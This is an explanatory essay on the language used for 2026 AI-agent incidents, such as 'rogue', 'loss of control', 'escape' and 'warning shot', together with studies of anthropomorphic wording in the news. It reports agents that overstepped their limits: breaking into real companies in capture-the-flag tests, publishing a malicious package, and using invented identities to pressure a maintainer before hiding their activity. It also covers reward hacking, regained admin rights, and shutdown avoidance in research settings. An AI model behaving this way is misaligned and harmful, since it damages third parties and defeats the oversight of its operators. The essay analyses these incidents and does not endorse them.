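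In this scheme, calling an event "rogue" means it was not just an accident. But the events of 2026 fit more than one category. Testers left connections open, which is an organisational failure, and agents then pursued a score in ways nobody had intended, which looks like proxy gaming. The term also suggests different scales of harm, since a reader who knows this literature may associate "rogue AI" with human extinction, while another thinks of a corrupt policeman.

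### Four implications and three cases

Of the older rogues, the trader is the nearest to what headlines suggest about AI agents. Calling someone a rogue trader implies that:

- there was a rule;
- he knew the rule;
- he broke it for ends of his own;
- he was an exception among traders.

Calling an elephant "rogue" implies only the last of these four claims. The tests at Anthropic and AISI, and the attack on Hugging Face, show how many of the four are true of AI agents.

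Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude got into the systems of real organisations. The six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

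In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real website and broke in, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, read fictional setup instructions that told employees to install a software package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number and failed, then found an email provider that accepted it without one. The package was online for about an hour and ran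 on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

The newest model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the machine was real and had no connection with the exercise.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

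| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a rule? | Not in the instructions | Not in the instructions, but GitHub's terms of service forbade some of it | Yes: use only the flaw provided |
| Did the agents know it? | One model wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet | Unclear | Often: many noted that the attack was out of scope |
| Did they act for ends of their own? | Anthropic found no evidence of it | They were trying to solve the task | They were trying to get a better score |
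| Were they exceptions? | 6 runs in 141,006, but three different models | 10 runs in 122, nearly all with one model | Not among established users of the message board |

"Rogue" implies that a rule was broken, and in that respect it fits the Hugging Face agents best. Anthropic's models had been told, falsely, that they had no internet access, but nobody had told them to stay off the internet. AISI's agents had internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing there. AISI calls their actions "unsanctioned", which is accurate because an act can lack approval without anyone having forbidden it. The trade magazine Civil Service World was less careful, keeping AISI's word in the headline of *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during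 cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) but describing the models as going "rogue" in the line below.

A model can also learn rules in training, however. Companies train models to refuse harmful acts without being told each time, and Anthropic's models had this training. AISI says it had not been clear that such models needed an explicit instruction against deceiving strangers. Mythos 5 seems to have learned a rule of this sort. Early in its run, its chain of thought included the statement that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

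The model then argued that someone had staged the whole thing. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, though these were genuine, and it took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof. A person who argued this way would seem to be making excuses, but a model whose training data stops before 2026 may have little evidence to judge by, and the testers had told it that nothing around it was real.

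AISI is unsure whether its agents knew that their targets were real, and calls the evidence so far mixed. The agent that tidied up its earlier activity evidently treated the maintainer as someone who would object. This does not show that it thought the maintainer was real, because an agent playing an intruder in a simulation would also hide its activity from a simulated maintainer.

"Rogue" also implies that the agents had private ends, and this implication has the least support. Anthropic wrote that its models "did what their evaluation asked", and AISI wrote that its agents acted to complete the task. Mythos 5's search for a phone number was its own goal in Bengio's broad sense, since nobody had set it, but it was only a step towards the flag. The agents' behaviour looks more like cheating to complete an assigned task than acting for private gain.

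Anthropic slightly overstates its explanation in one place. It says that where a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. But Anthropic reports this reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and why the model carried on in the other two is unexplained. The behaviour of AISI's agents is not fully explained either. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still behaved in the same way.

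The last implication, that a rogue is an exception, is the most likely to reassure readers wrongly. Six runs in 141,006 is rare, though Anthropic does not say in how many of the others a model had an open connection and a reason to use it. AISI's figure of 10 in 122 combines models with very different rates. One of the ten runs was among 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among 43 with Mythos 5, or about one in five. In the Hugging Face case, about 500 of the message board's 1,200 users never joined the attack, but among its established users, the agents that stayed out were the exceptions.

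### The "War Games" objection

Some critics reject the word "rogue" for all such cases. "AI agents don't go rogue. That's something only humans do," writes a scholar of technology law and ethics in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a video game about nuclear war. He turns the game off, but the computer keeps trying to win it with real missiles.

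The author argues that software with a fixed objective will try every available way to achieve it. If the people in charge have not ruled out a method, the software cannot disobey them by using it. Computer scientists have known this for decades, so the companies could have set limits but did not. The author therefore objects to "rogue" mainly because it gives the impression that the companies could have done little to prevent the attacks, rather than because it humanises software.

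The National Interest's *Don't Tell Hollywood* made much the same argument earlier, about a widely reported story of a military drone in a simulation. The officer who told the story later described it as a thought experiment. The article compares the drone to a sorting program that is supposed to pick out red marbles but also takes a few blue ones. People would look for a fault in the program's code, inputs or sensors rather than suspect malice.

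Anthropic's evidence gives this objection considerable support. The company thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly said which systems were in scope. The objection is much weaker in the Hugging Face case, where the instructions did contain a limit and many agents noted that they were exceeding it.

It also doesn't easily explain why one model stopped. That model had a similar objective to the other two and no instruction to leave real companies alone. If it had simply been pursuing a fixed objective by all possible means, it would have carried on. Models evidently differ in what they will do without an explicit limit, presumably because of their training. The companies are still responsible for this, but fixing it is harder than adding a sentence to the instructions.

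Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, makes the objection about a different set of events, in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government sites while looking for information. He says that "rogue" implies "*independently* deciding to do something that was prohibited", and that these agents' acts were unexpected but not restricted. The definition is good, but his evidence is weaker. He infers that there were no restrictions from a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says only that the company is reviewing how its agents used the internet. He also suggests that OpenAI wanted to see whether the agents would hack, but his only evidence is that the company had not stopped them.

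In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word one of those "unhelpful anthropomorphisms that are great for clickbait headlines". He does not think the events were minor, and describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to pass messages and imitated its administrator's name by replacing one letter with a Cyrillic lookalike. But avoiding "rogue" evidently does not prevent overstatement. Moody introduces AISI's case as one of three in which agents evaded their sandboxes, although AISI says explicitly that its agents did not. Nolan (2026) makes a similar mistake in Fortune, writing that Claude "broke out" of its test environment. Anthropic says that the connection was open and that Claude never deliberately tried to escape.

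In a Substack essay, Warwick Powell disagrees both with people who see intention in the agents and with people who blame the makers for poor control. He thinks the trouble is language itself. In his view, words never fix a single meaning, so an agent that works by recombining them will keep finding continuations its makers did not foresee, and nobody can control it by decree. It is hard to think of a test for this general theory. But his practical point has some support, because AISI had not foreseen that an agent with permission to download tools would use its connection to put pressure on a stranger.

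### "Exactly what human beings told them to do"

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC programme *The World This Weekend* that describing AI systems in human terms "does carry a lot of risk". In the Anthropic case, he said, the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed quotes Seth in his Fortune column of 7 August and, a few paragraphs later, cites AISI's statement that risks around autonomy and deception had appeared "without specific prompting". Anyone reading quickly would think the two statements flatly contradict each other.

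The two statements are about different incidents. Seth limited his to Anthropic, whose three incidents became public on 30 July. AISI was describing its own tests, which it disclosed on 4 August. The programme airs on Sundays, so Seth was probably speaking on 2 August, before AISI's disclosure.

The statements from Seth and AISI would not quite contradict each other even if they were about the same event. Seth is talking about the goal, which people had set in both cases. AISI is talking about the method, and means that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to publish malware on a public registry either, so "exactly" is too strong even for the Anthropic case. The word also leaves out the model's own note that this was surely not the intended solution.

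### The case for the word

A defender of "rogue" could argue from dictionaries that the word doesn't imply a will. The American Heritage Dictionary includes the sense "operating outside normal or desirable controls", and another for things that are large, destructive and unpredictable, such as a rogue tornado. Merriam-Webster's entry includes a rogue wave. On this argument, "rogue" can describe a program as it describes a wave, without settling whether machines have minds.

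In this sense, "rogue" fits all three cases, including the two in which nobody had stated a rule, because a control can be desirable before anyone has installed it. AISI uses nearly the same criterion when it warns of agents that take "unintended action beyond their authorised scope". Bengio's definition also doesn't require the machine to have a will.

The alternatives also have faults. "Malfunction" suggests that something broke, whereas these agents were alarmingly competent. "Misconfiguration" describes the testers' mistake but not what the agents did with it. "Unauthorised action" is accurate, but it covers trivial acts as well as serious ones. Headline writers need a short word for a program that has done something serious that its operators did not intend, and "rogue" has long been used for this sort of purpose.

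This is a good defence of the adjective but a weaker one of "went rogue", because waves do not *go* rogue. Dictionary.com's entry for *rogue* defines the idiom as "to stop being obedient or predictable". A program can become unpredictable, but obedience comes first in the definition and suggests someone who used to follow orders. Even the American Heritage Dictionary illustrates "outside normal or desirable controls" with a rogue trader. An agent takes instructions, writes messages and invents false identities, so it is much easier to confuse with a trader than a wave is. Experiments would be needed to show how many readers confuse them.

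The defence also doesn't remove the implication of rarity, because a rogue wave is a rare kind of wave. By September, Homeland Security Newswire counted four companies that Claude had hacked, one more than in Anthropic's July disclosure, and three that Google's Gemini had hacked in experiments. Higgins quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" of problematic behaviour, though some of these came from tests meant to provoke it. Given these numbers, a reader who takes "rogue" to mean a single aberrant system will worry too much about that system and too little about the rest.

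## What "losing control" can mean

A driver can lose control of a car by skidding on ice or, in a different sense, by having it stolen. People use "losing control of AI" at least as loosely, both for an agent that deletes the wrong file and for the end of human rule on Earth. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". The paper adds that a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails would technically count.

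The phrase covers at least five different claims:

- An agent does something it had no permission to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, mention a coding agent that wiped a live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This happened.
- Nobody is watching. OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began. This happened too.
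- Somebody tries to stop a system and fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) mentions models that modified code to avoid a shutdown, but those were in research settings. The nearest case outside an experiment is the server that OpenAI rebuilt in July, which interrupted its agents' messages for only two days.
- Nobody can ever stop it. Suppose a system copies itself onto computers in dozens of countries, and makes new copies faster than people can find and delete the old ones. This is hypothetical.
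- People come to depend on it. Suppose a government hands its tax and benefits offices over to AI bit by bit, until it has no staff left who could run them or overrule a decision. This is hypothetical as well, and no machine in it has disobeyed anyone.

A survey that asks whether people fear losing control of AI may collect answers to any of these.

### Official definitions

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for very severe cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, adopts its definition, under which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of the report used the wording "no clear path to regaining control", which Stix and colleagues pointed out left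 it unclear whether cases with a very expensive recovery would count. The 2026 definition includes those cases.

The European Union defines loss of control in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The European Commission released the code in July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It defines the risk as coming from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

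This definition is much easier to meet. The "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and "reliably" means that losing it now and then may be enough. Stix and colleagues say that a model that cheats on a test arguably qualifies, since the user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. The wiped database qualifies too. Neither event comes close to meeting the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control without difficulty.

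The sentence "OpenAI lost control of its agents in July" is therefore true by one official definition and false by the other. The EU code defines a risk that companies should look for, and was not meant to help reporters classify events. But headlines about lost control rarely make clear which meaning the writer had in mind, even though one is far more serious than the other.

Other definitions fall in between. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would count it as loss of control when a system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, a definition that covers every incident in this report. A 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads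 to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", which is closer to the claim that nobody was watching.

Some researchers grade events instead of setting a single threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has warning levels up to 5, at which "corrective measures" have become "ineffective". Stix and colleagues use three grades. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. On this scale the attack on Hugging Face was presumably a deviation.

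The scale's dollar figure makes it look more solid than it is. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost for. They plotted these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but used the same cost estimate for both, so the graph cannot show a case that is mild but permanent. They acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect, and the three grades are useful without it.

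Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that most of this literature defines the loss without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. This approach describes the events of July more exactly than either official definition. OpenAI could not control what its agents did, but it could still decide whether they ran. Hugging Face never had any control over the agents. It lost control of some of its own servers and regained it on 13 July by cancelling the stolen credentials.

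Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty AI system disrupted a country's food supply, the government would have lost control of it even though nothing else had gained control. The phrase "losing control *to* AI" doesn't cover such cases.

### What pilots mean by it

Aviation has used the phrase for decades. "Loss of control in flight" is one of the standard categories that accident investigators use for crashes. Stix and colleagues say it usually means a deviation from the intended flight path. In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings could no longer hold the aircraft up, and it fell into the sea with 228 people on board. Investigators can place a crash in this category without suggesting that the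 aircraft had intentions or deciding who was to blame.

The same is true when a machine works against its pilots. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a wrong sensor reading led the flight software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. One could say that the software resisted them, but investigators looked for the explanation in the sensor, the software's design, the pilots' training and how regulators had approved the aircraft. A machine can be very hard to overrule without wanting to win, and this is relevant when a news story reports that an AI system "resisted" a shutdown.

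Another category, "controlled flight into terrain", covers accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain without realising it is there. AI can also be under control without being safe, as when a model faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such definitions help much with AI. They found that other industries use the phrase for different things. In the nuclear industry, for example, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing piece of radioactive material. They also found that none of these industries has had to deal with a system that itself "drives" the loss of control, though the 737 MAX is at least a partial counterexample. A more serious difficulty is that an agent's task, unlike a flight, usually has no intended path, so investigators have less to measure a deviation against.

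### Escape, containment, leash, genie

Reports of lost control tend to come with words for containers and restraints. Each of these makes a different assumption about the boundary.

| Word | Who set the boundary | Was it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | A jailer, against the will of the prisoner | Yes, until the prisoner defeated it |
| Containment | Engineers or doctors, around something dangerous | It should have been, and a leak is their failure |
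| Leash | An owner, who holds the other end | Only as long as the owner holds on |
| Genie out of the bottle | Somebody else, long ago | Yes, until a person opened it |

The word "escape" makes the agents seem most capable and the company least at fault. OpenAI's agents did get past a barrier, and finding the flaw in the package server took skill, but that server was an opening OpenAI had deliberately made. Readers who picture a prison wall will probably overestimate how hard the agents had to work.

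"Containment" suits the July case better. It doesn't imply a prisoner, since nobody thinks a virus or a radioactive gas wants to get out, and it directs attention to whoever built the container. However, it suggests something passive, like gas leaking through an existing hole, when the agents actively searched for a way out.

The "leash" metaphor implies that companies are responsible for their AI agents, as an owner is for a dog that bites someone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue the same without the metaphor in an essay reported by The Indian Express. They say companies should answer for any harm their agents do, including unintended harm and harm done during internal testing. But the metaphor also implies that somebody is in control of the agents, and nobody was for much of July.

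The genie out of the bottle is the most fatalistic of the four metaphors. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, though, a fisherman opens a sealed jar, releases a jinni that means to kill him, and gets it back inside by saying he doesn't believe it could ever have fitted. Regaining control of the July agents was easier than that.

These words are only a few of the many metaphors used for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies, including an animal, which might be kept on a leash, and a demon, which is similar to a genie. It argues that the choice of analogy can affect which problems reach lawmakers and which remedies seem natural. For example, "escape" might suggest the need for a stronger wall, "leash" the need for a more attentive owner, and "genie" that little can be done once it is out of the bottle.

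### "Warning shot"

OpenAI's August report called the attack a "warning shot", as The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* notes. According to The Indian Express, the company meant a warning for itself and "for the world". The Institute for Security and Technology had used the phrase in the title of its *Q&A* before the attack.

A literal warning shot is deliberate. A naval officer has a gun fired across another ship's bow to show that the next shell could hit. The metaphor therefore implies that someone fired, meant to miss, and was not among those warned. None of this is true of the July incident. The agents were not trying to warn anybody, and they hit Hugging Face, which had to deal with intruders on its servers. OpenAI, which counts itself among those warned, had launched the agents.

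AI researchers mostly use the phrase more loosely, for a limited accident that alerts people to a larger danger, and OpenAI's use is fair in that sense. The company was also fairly candid about its own product, although "for the world" extends the lesson well beyond OpenAI. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies present a system as autonomous and themselves as "a concerned steward of something larger than itself" when harm is spectacular, but present the same system as a tool that somebody misused when harm is mundane.

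The EU's code uses a plainer term, "near miss", for a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", and tells companies to look for patterns in near misses. The term doesn't imply an attacker. The break-in itself, though, looks more like an incident than a near miss, or at most a near miss for something worse, because the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

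Whether the July attack was such a warning depends on what it is evidence for. Stix and colleagues caution that if people call every misbehaving chatbot a loss of control, they will be "crying wolf", and the public may come to regard the whole subject as fantasy. They also caution that a real early warning is harder to recognise when the term has no agreed meaning.

### From the incidents to the strongest sense

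An argument that leads from the events of 2026 to a permanent loss of control needs something like these premises:

1. Agents do things they have no permission to do, sometimes after noting that they should not.
2. Agents get past barriers that people have put up to hold them.
3. Agents will hold on to some goal and act to prevent people from stopping them.
4. The abilities of agents will grow faster than the safeguards around them.
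5. Agents will be able to keep running without the computers, money and electricity that people now give them.

The incidents firmly establish the first premise. They also support the second, but many of the barriers were poor, and getting past those does not show that an agent could get past strong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that much would depend on the organisations that deploy AI. They now accept that companies have applied basic controls less well than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments.

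The third premise has little support. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own. The Hugging Face record is mostly consistent with this. Agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to survive. However, on 19 July agents used key material from earlier runs to regain administrator rights, which is some evidence against this view. An agent might also resist a shutdown without having a goal of its own, simply because it cannot finish its task if it is stopped.

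The fourth premise is a forecast. Agents have clearly become more capable, but safeguards can also improve, and the July incidents mostly showed how bad one company's safeguards were in one month. The incidents provide almost no evidence on the fifth premise, because OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's machines until they used up their budgets or something stopped them.

Academic writing on the subject is weakest on the last two premises, if Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are right. For *AI going rogue?*, the three researchers, based in Germany and Switzerland, searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk, meaning risk to the survival or future of humanity. They found 233 items and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

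Bareis and colleagues looked for assumptions that the papers relied on without defending. Some papers start with AI as it exists and then move to artificial general intelligence, a system that equals or surpasses people, without explaining how the first becomes the second. Many also tied the danger to consciousness or sentience and assumed that more computing would produce them. Some described a sudden "flash" in which control disappears before anyone can react. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, money or political conditions that such a future would require. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should put first. They borrow the phrase to describe problems that are more pleasant to think about than the real ones.

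Their complaint about material conditions is sound, and the July attack supports it. As far as anyone knows, a mass stoppage of the agents and the cancellation of some credentials ended the attack, and neither required a better argument about machine minds. Anyone who claims that a future system could not be stopped should explain what it would run on and who would pay for it.

The review is less convincing as an assessment of the danger itself. Its search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", so it was likely to find dramatic papers. The databases leave out preprints and company reports, where much technical research on AI safety appears, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some of the views in the field. An assumption may also be true even if nobody has defended it. Their criticism of talk about consciousness does not apply to the official definitions of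 lost control, which, like the aviation category, do not require a conscious machine.

The search also predates the incidents by almost two years, so the review could not cover the most common reply to it today. In the Indian Express's short version, if present agents can already find loopholes and get round restrictions, more capable ones could be much harder to contain. On this view, small failures that people recover from are evidence about larger ones that they might not recover from.

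An aircraft stall at ten thousand metres is usually recoverable, but the same stall just after take-off may kill everyone on board because the crew has less room to correct it. An airline whose planes kept stalling at high altitude could not defend its safety record by saying that every crew had recovered. Similarly, OpenAI's nine days of not knowing matter more than the damage the agents did in that time, because a more capable agent could have used those days to do something worse.

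This works where the small failure and the large one have the same cause. Reward hacking is a plausible common cause, since the training that taught agents to cheat on a test could teach later ones to cheat more skilfully. It works less well for showing that a loss of control would be permanent. Chin and colleagues note that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Each recovery from a small failure is also slight evidence that people can regain control. Losing control in the strongest sense requires a system that, unlike a stalled aircraft, tries to stop people from regaining control, or one that people have no means of reaching.

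Sceptics also face a problem, because direct proof that nobody can regain control would come only once nobody could. People who want to avoid that outcome have to rely on indirect evidence. The Indian Express suggests three kinds: agents that pursue their own goals, agents that resist attempts to stop them, and agents that repeatedly break through controls meant to contain them. Evidence of the first two is still largely missing outside experiments, but evidence of the third has begun to accumulate.

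### The training pauses

According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said that it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It had already suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios.

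OpenAI's pauses count against both the claim that humans can no longer stop these systems and the claim that the company has them under control. If OpenAI could have relied on its agents to stay within their limits, it would have had no reason to halt work on its best models. In the terms of the EU's code, OpenAI could still "shut down" its models but could not "reliably direct" them.

After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. Nobody had doubted that people could keep it on the ground, but engineers needed time to find out whether pilots could fly it safely. OpenAI's pause served a similar purpose, except that OpenAI imposed the pause itself and will decide when the repairs are good enough.

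How long a company remains able to stop its systems also depends on how much disruption stopping them would cause. A halt in training delays OpenAI's work and costs it money. Switching off agents that hospitals and banks had come to rely on would do much more harm to other people, and the agents' owners might put it off for that reason alone, even if no agent resisted.

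## How often news and company texts describe AI as an actor

Critics of words like "rogue" mostly argue from examples, which were easy to find in the summer of 2026. A few researchers have measured how often large collections of text describe AI as something that thinks, speaks or acts. One team found such wording uncommon in the news, while another found it in 88 per cent of news articles. Both findings can be right because the teams counted different things, and neither team set out to count "rogue".

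### Mental verbs

Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and two colleagues found that news texts rarely pair AI with mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows". For their study, published in *Technical Communication Quarterly* in November 2025, they searched for such verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" in News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries. The most frequent mental verb with "AI" was "needs", with 661 cases, and with "ChatGPT" it was "knows", with 32, according to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026), a reprint of their university's announcement.

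The researchers had expected far more such descriptions. In *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, Draisey (2026) quotes Aune, who called the result "the exact opposite of what I was expecting".

Even the 661 cases include many that are not anthropomorphic. "AI needs large amounts of data" is much like "the car needs gas". "AI needs to be trained" implies that an unnamed person should do the training. "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing a person. "Learns" is also ambiguous, since it can suggest a pupil or just refer to the technical process of machine learning. The researchers concluded that anthropomorphism is a matter of degree, so someone has to read the sentences after a computer has counted the verbs.

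These 661 pairings work out at about one per 30 million words, but most news has nothing to do with AI, so that rate alone doesn't show how rare they are in writing about AI. The share of sentences about AI that contain a mental verb would be more useful.

A search for "AI knows" would miss nearly all of the July headlines. Their subjects were usually "models" and "agents", and their verbs were "hacked", "escaped" and "broke free", which describe actions rather than mental states. The study is therefore good evidence that reporters seldom write that AI knows or means something, but weak evidence about how often they describe it as an actor.

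*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) reports that annotators found at least one anthropomorphic description of AI in 88 per cent of the news articles they marked up and 74 per cent of the abstracts, which came from language technology research papers published in the same year as the articles. One instance was enough for a text to count, and news articles are usually much longer than abstracts, so the gap may reflect length as much as journalists' habits.

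### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, had a better base for calculating how often the news describes AI as an actor. They extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI from 5,846 articles on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

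A program then labelled the roles in each sentence using FrameNet, a database of typical situations. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example, "warning" indicates a situation with a speaker (the artists) and a topic (using such images). The researchers looked for sentences in which AI had the role of thinker or speaker.

Such sentences fell from 3.22 per cent of the total before the launch to 2.33 per cent after it, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was much more news about AI. People who read only AI stories came across this wording in a smaller share of sentences, but general readers probably saw it far more often.

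Part of the fall came from one celebrity-news formula that became much less common after the launch. Over a fifth of the earlier sentences came from articles in which a site used an image generator to age a famous face and announced what "AI thinks" the person would look like at 70. The phrases "AI said" and "we asked AI" became more common after the launch.

By contrast, the share of articles with at least one danger-related expression rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two annotators read 400 of the danger-related sentences. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Vague threats, with no particular harm specified, roughly doubled.

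Alarm about AI grew while the share of sentences that described it as thinking or speaking fell. This suggests that a text can frighten people without humanising AI. Much of the new concern was about fraud and abuse, and a story about a criminal who uses ChatGPT to write convincing emails can be worrying without implying that the program has a mind.

The annotators found anthropomorphism much harder to agree on than danger. They agreed on the category of only 65 per cent of the thinker-or-speaker sentences from the earlier period and 59.5 per cent from the later one. The annotator with a background in computer science tended to see no anthropomorphism or an established technical term where the one from the social sciences saw human traits, so any count of anthropomorphism depends a good deal on the annotator.

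Ryazanov and colleagues would also have missed the Daily Beast's "Rogue AI Escapes Human Control". Their filter accepted "AI" only when it stood alone or after a very short word such as "the", so "rogue AI" would not have qualified. The verb would not have counted either, because escaping is not thinking or speaking.

### How AnthroScore rates a sentence

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, wanted a measure that does not depend on a list of suspicious words. Their method uses the fact that English speakers normally say "he" or "she" of a person and "it" of a thing. It has four steps:

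1. Hide the word for the technology. "The algorithms also picked up on racial biases" becomes "____ also picked up on racial biases".
2. Have a language model trained to fill gaps estimate how likely each possible word is in that position.
3. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, and separately those of the non-human pronouns.
4. Divide the first total by the second and take the natural logarithm:

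score = ln (P_human / P_non-human)

If the human pronouns have a total probability of 6 per cent and the non-human ones 2 per cent, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. Equal totals would give a score of 0, and reversed totals would give about −1.1. To check the method, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they considered anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores.

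Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics, and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news items that cited those papers. The news headlines scored higher than the abstracts. Scores in the abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023, but the researchers found no significant rise in the headlines. The average score in a random sample of their sentences was −3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the pronoun "it", so a higher average for headlines need not mean that a typical headline treats software as a person.

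In the news, the verbs "say", "beat" and "fool" were typical of high-scoring sentences, and "develop", "use" and "build" were typical of low-scoring ones. The second group mostly describes what people do with software.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reports that the share of abstracts with anthropomorphic language rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. It counts an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above zero. Among papers that mention large language models, the share was 48 per cent in December 2024. Reporters who take their wording from researchers therefore encounter more anthropomorphic language than before.

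AnthroScore probably becomes less reliable over time. *AnthroSet* (2025) tested the approach on 600 human-annotated sentences and phrases, and found that it is weakened by the way it hides words and by increasingly anthropomorphic AI terminology. If the gap-filling model was trained on thousands of sentences in which software "answers" and "decides", it may rate "it" as more likely before those verbs, and the score will fall although the wording is the same. The method could also miss "rogue" altogether, because if the program hides the whole phrase "rogue AI", it scores only the rest of the sentence.

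Nobody seems to have published a count of how often "rogue", "swarm" or "loss of control" appears in coverage of the 2026 incidents. A simple word search would not be enough, because it would also count articles that object to the words. For example, two of the critics' headlines, in Techdirt and in Higgins's column, contain "rogue".

Even a good count of such wording would not measure its influence on readers. Aune's team suggests that future researchers examine whether rare wording has an outsized effect, and one vivid headline could affect readers more than many forgettable ones. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Petersen (2025) found that describing AI as an agent made readers hold it more responsible for outcomes, while Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little or no immediate effect on opinions.

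### Eight kinds of wording

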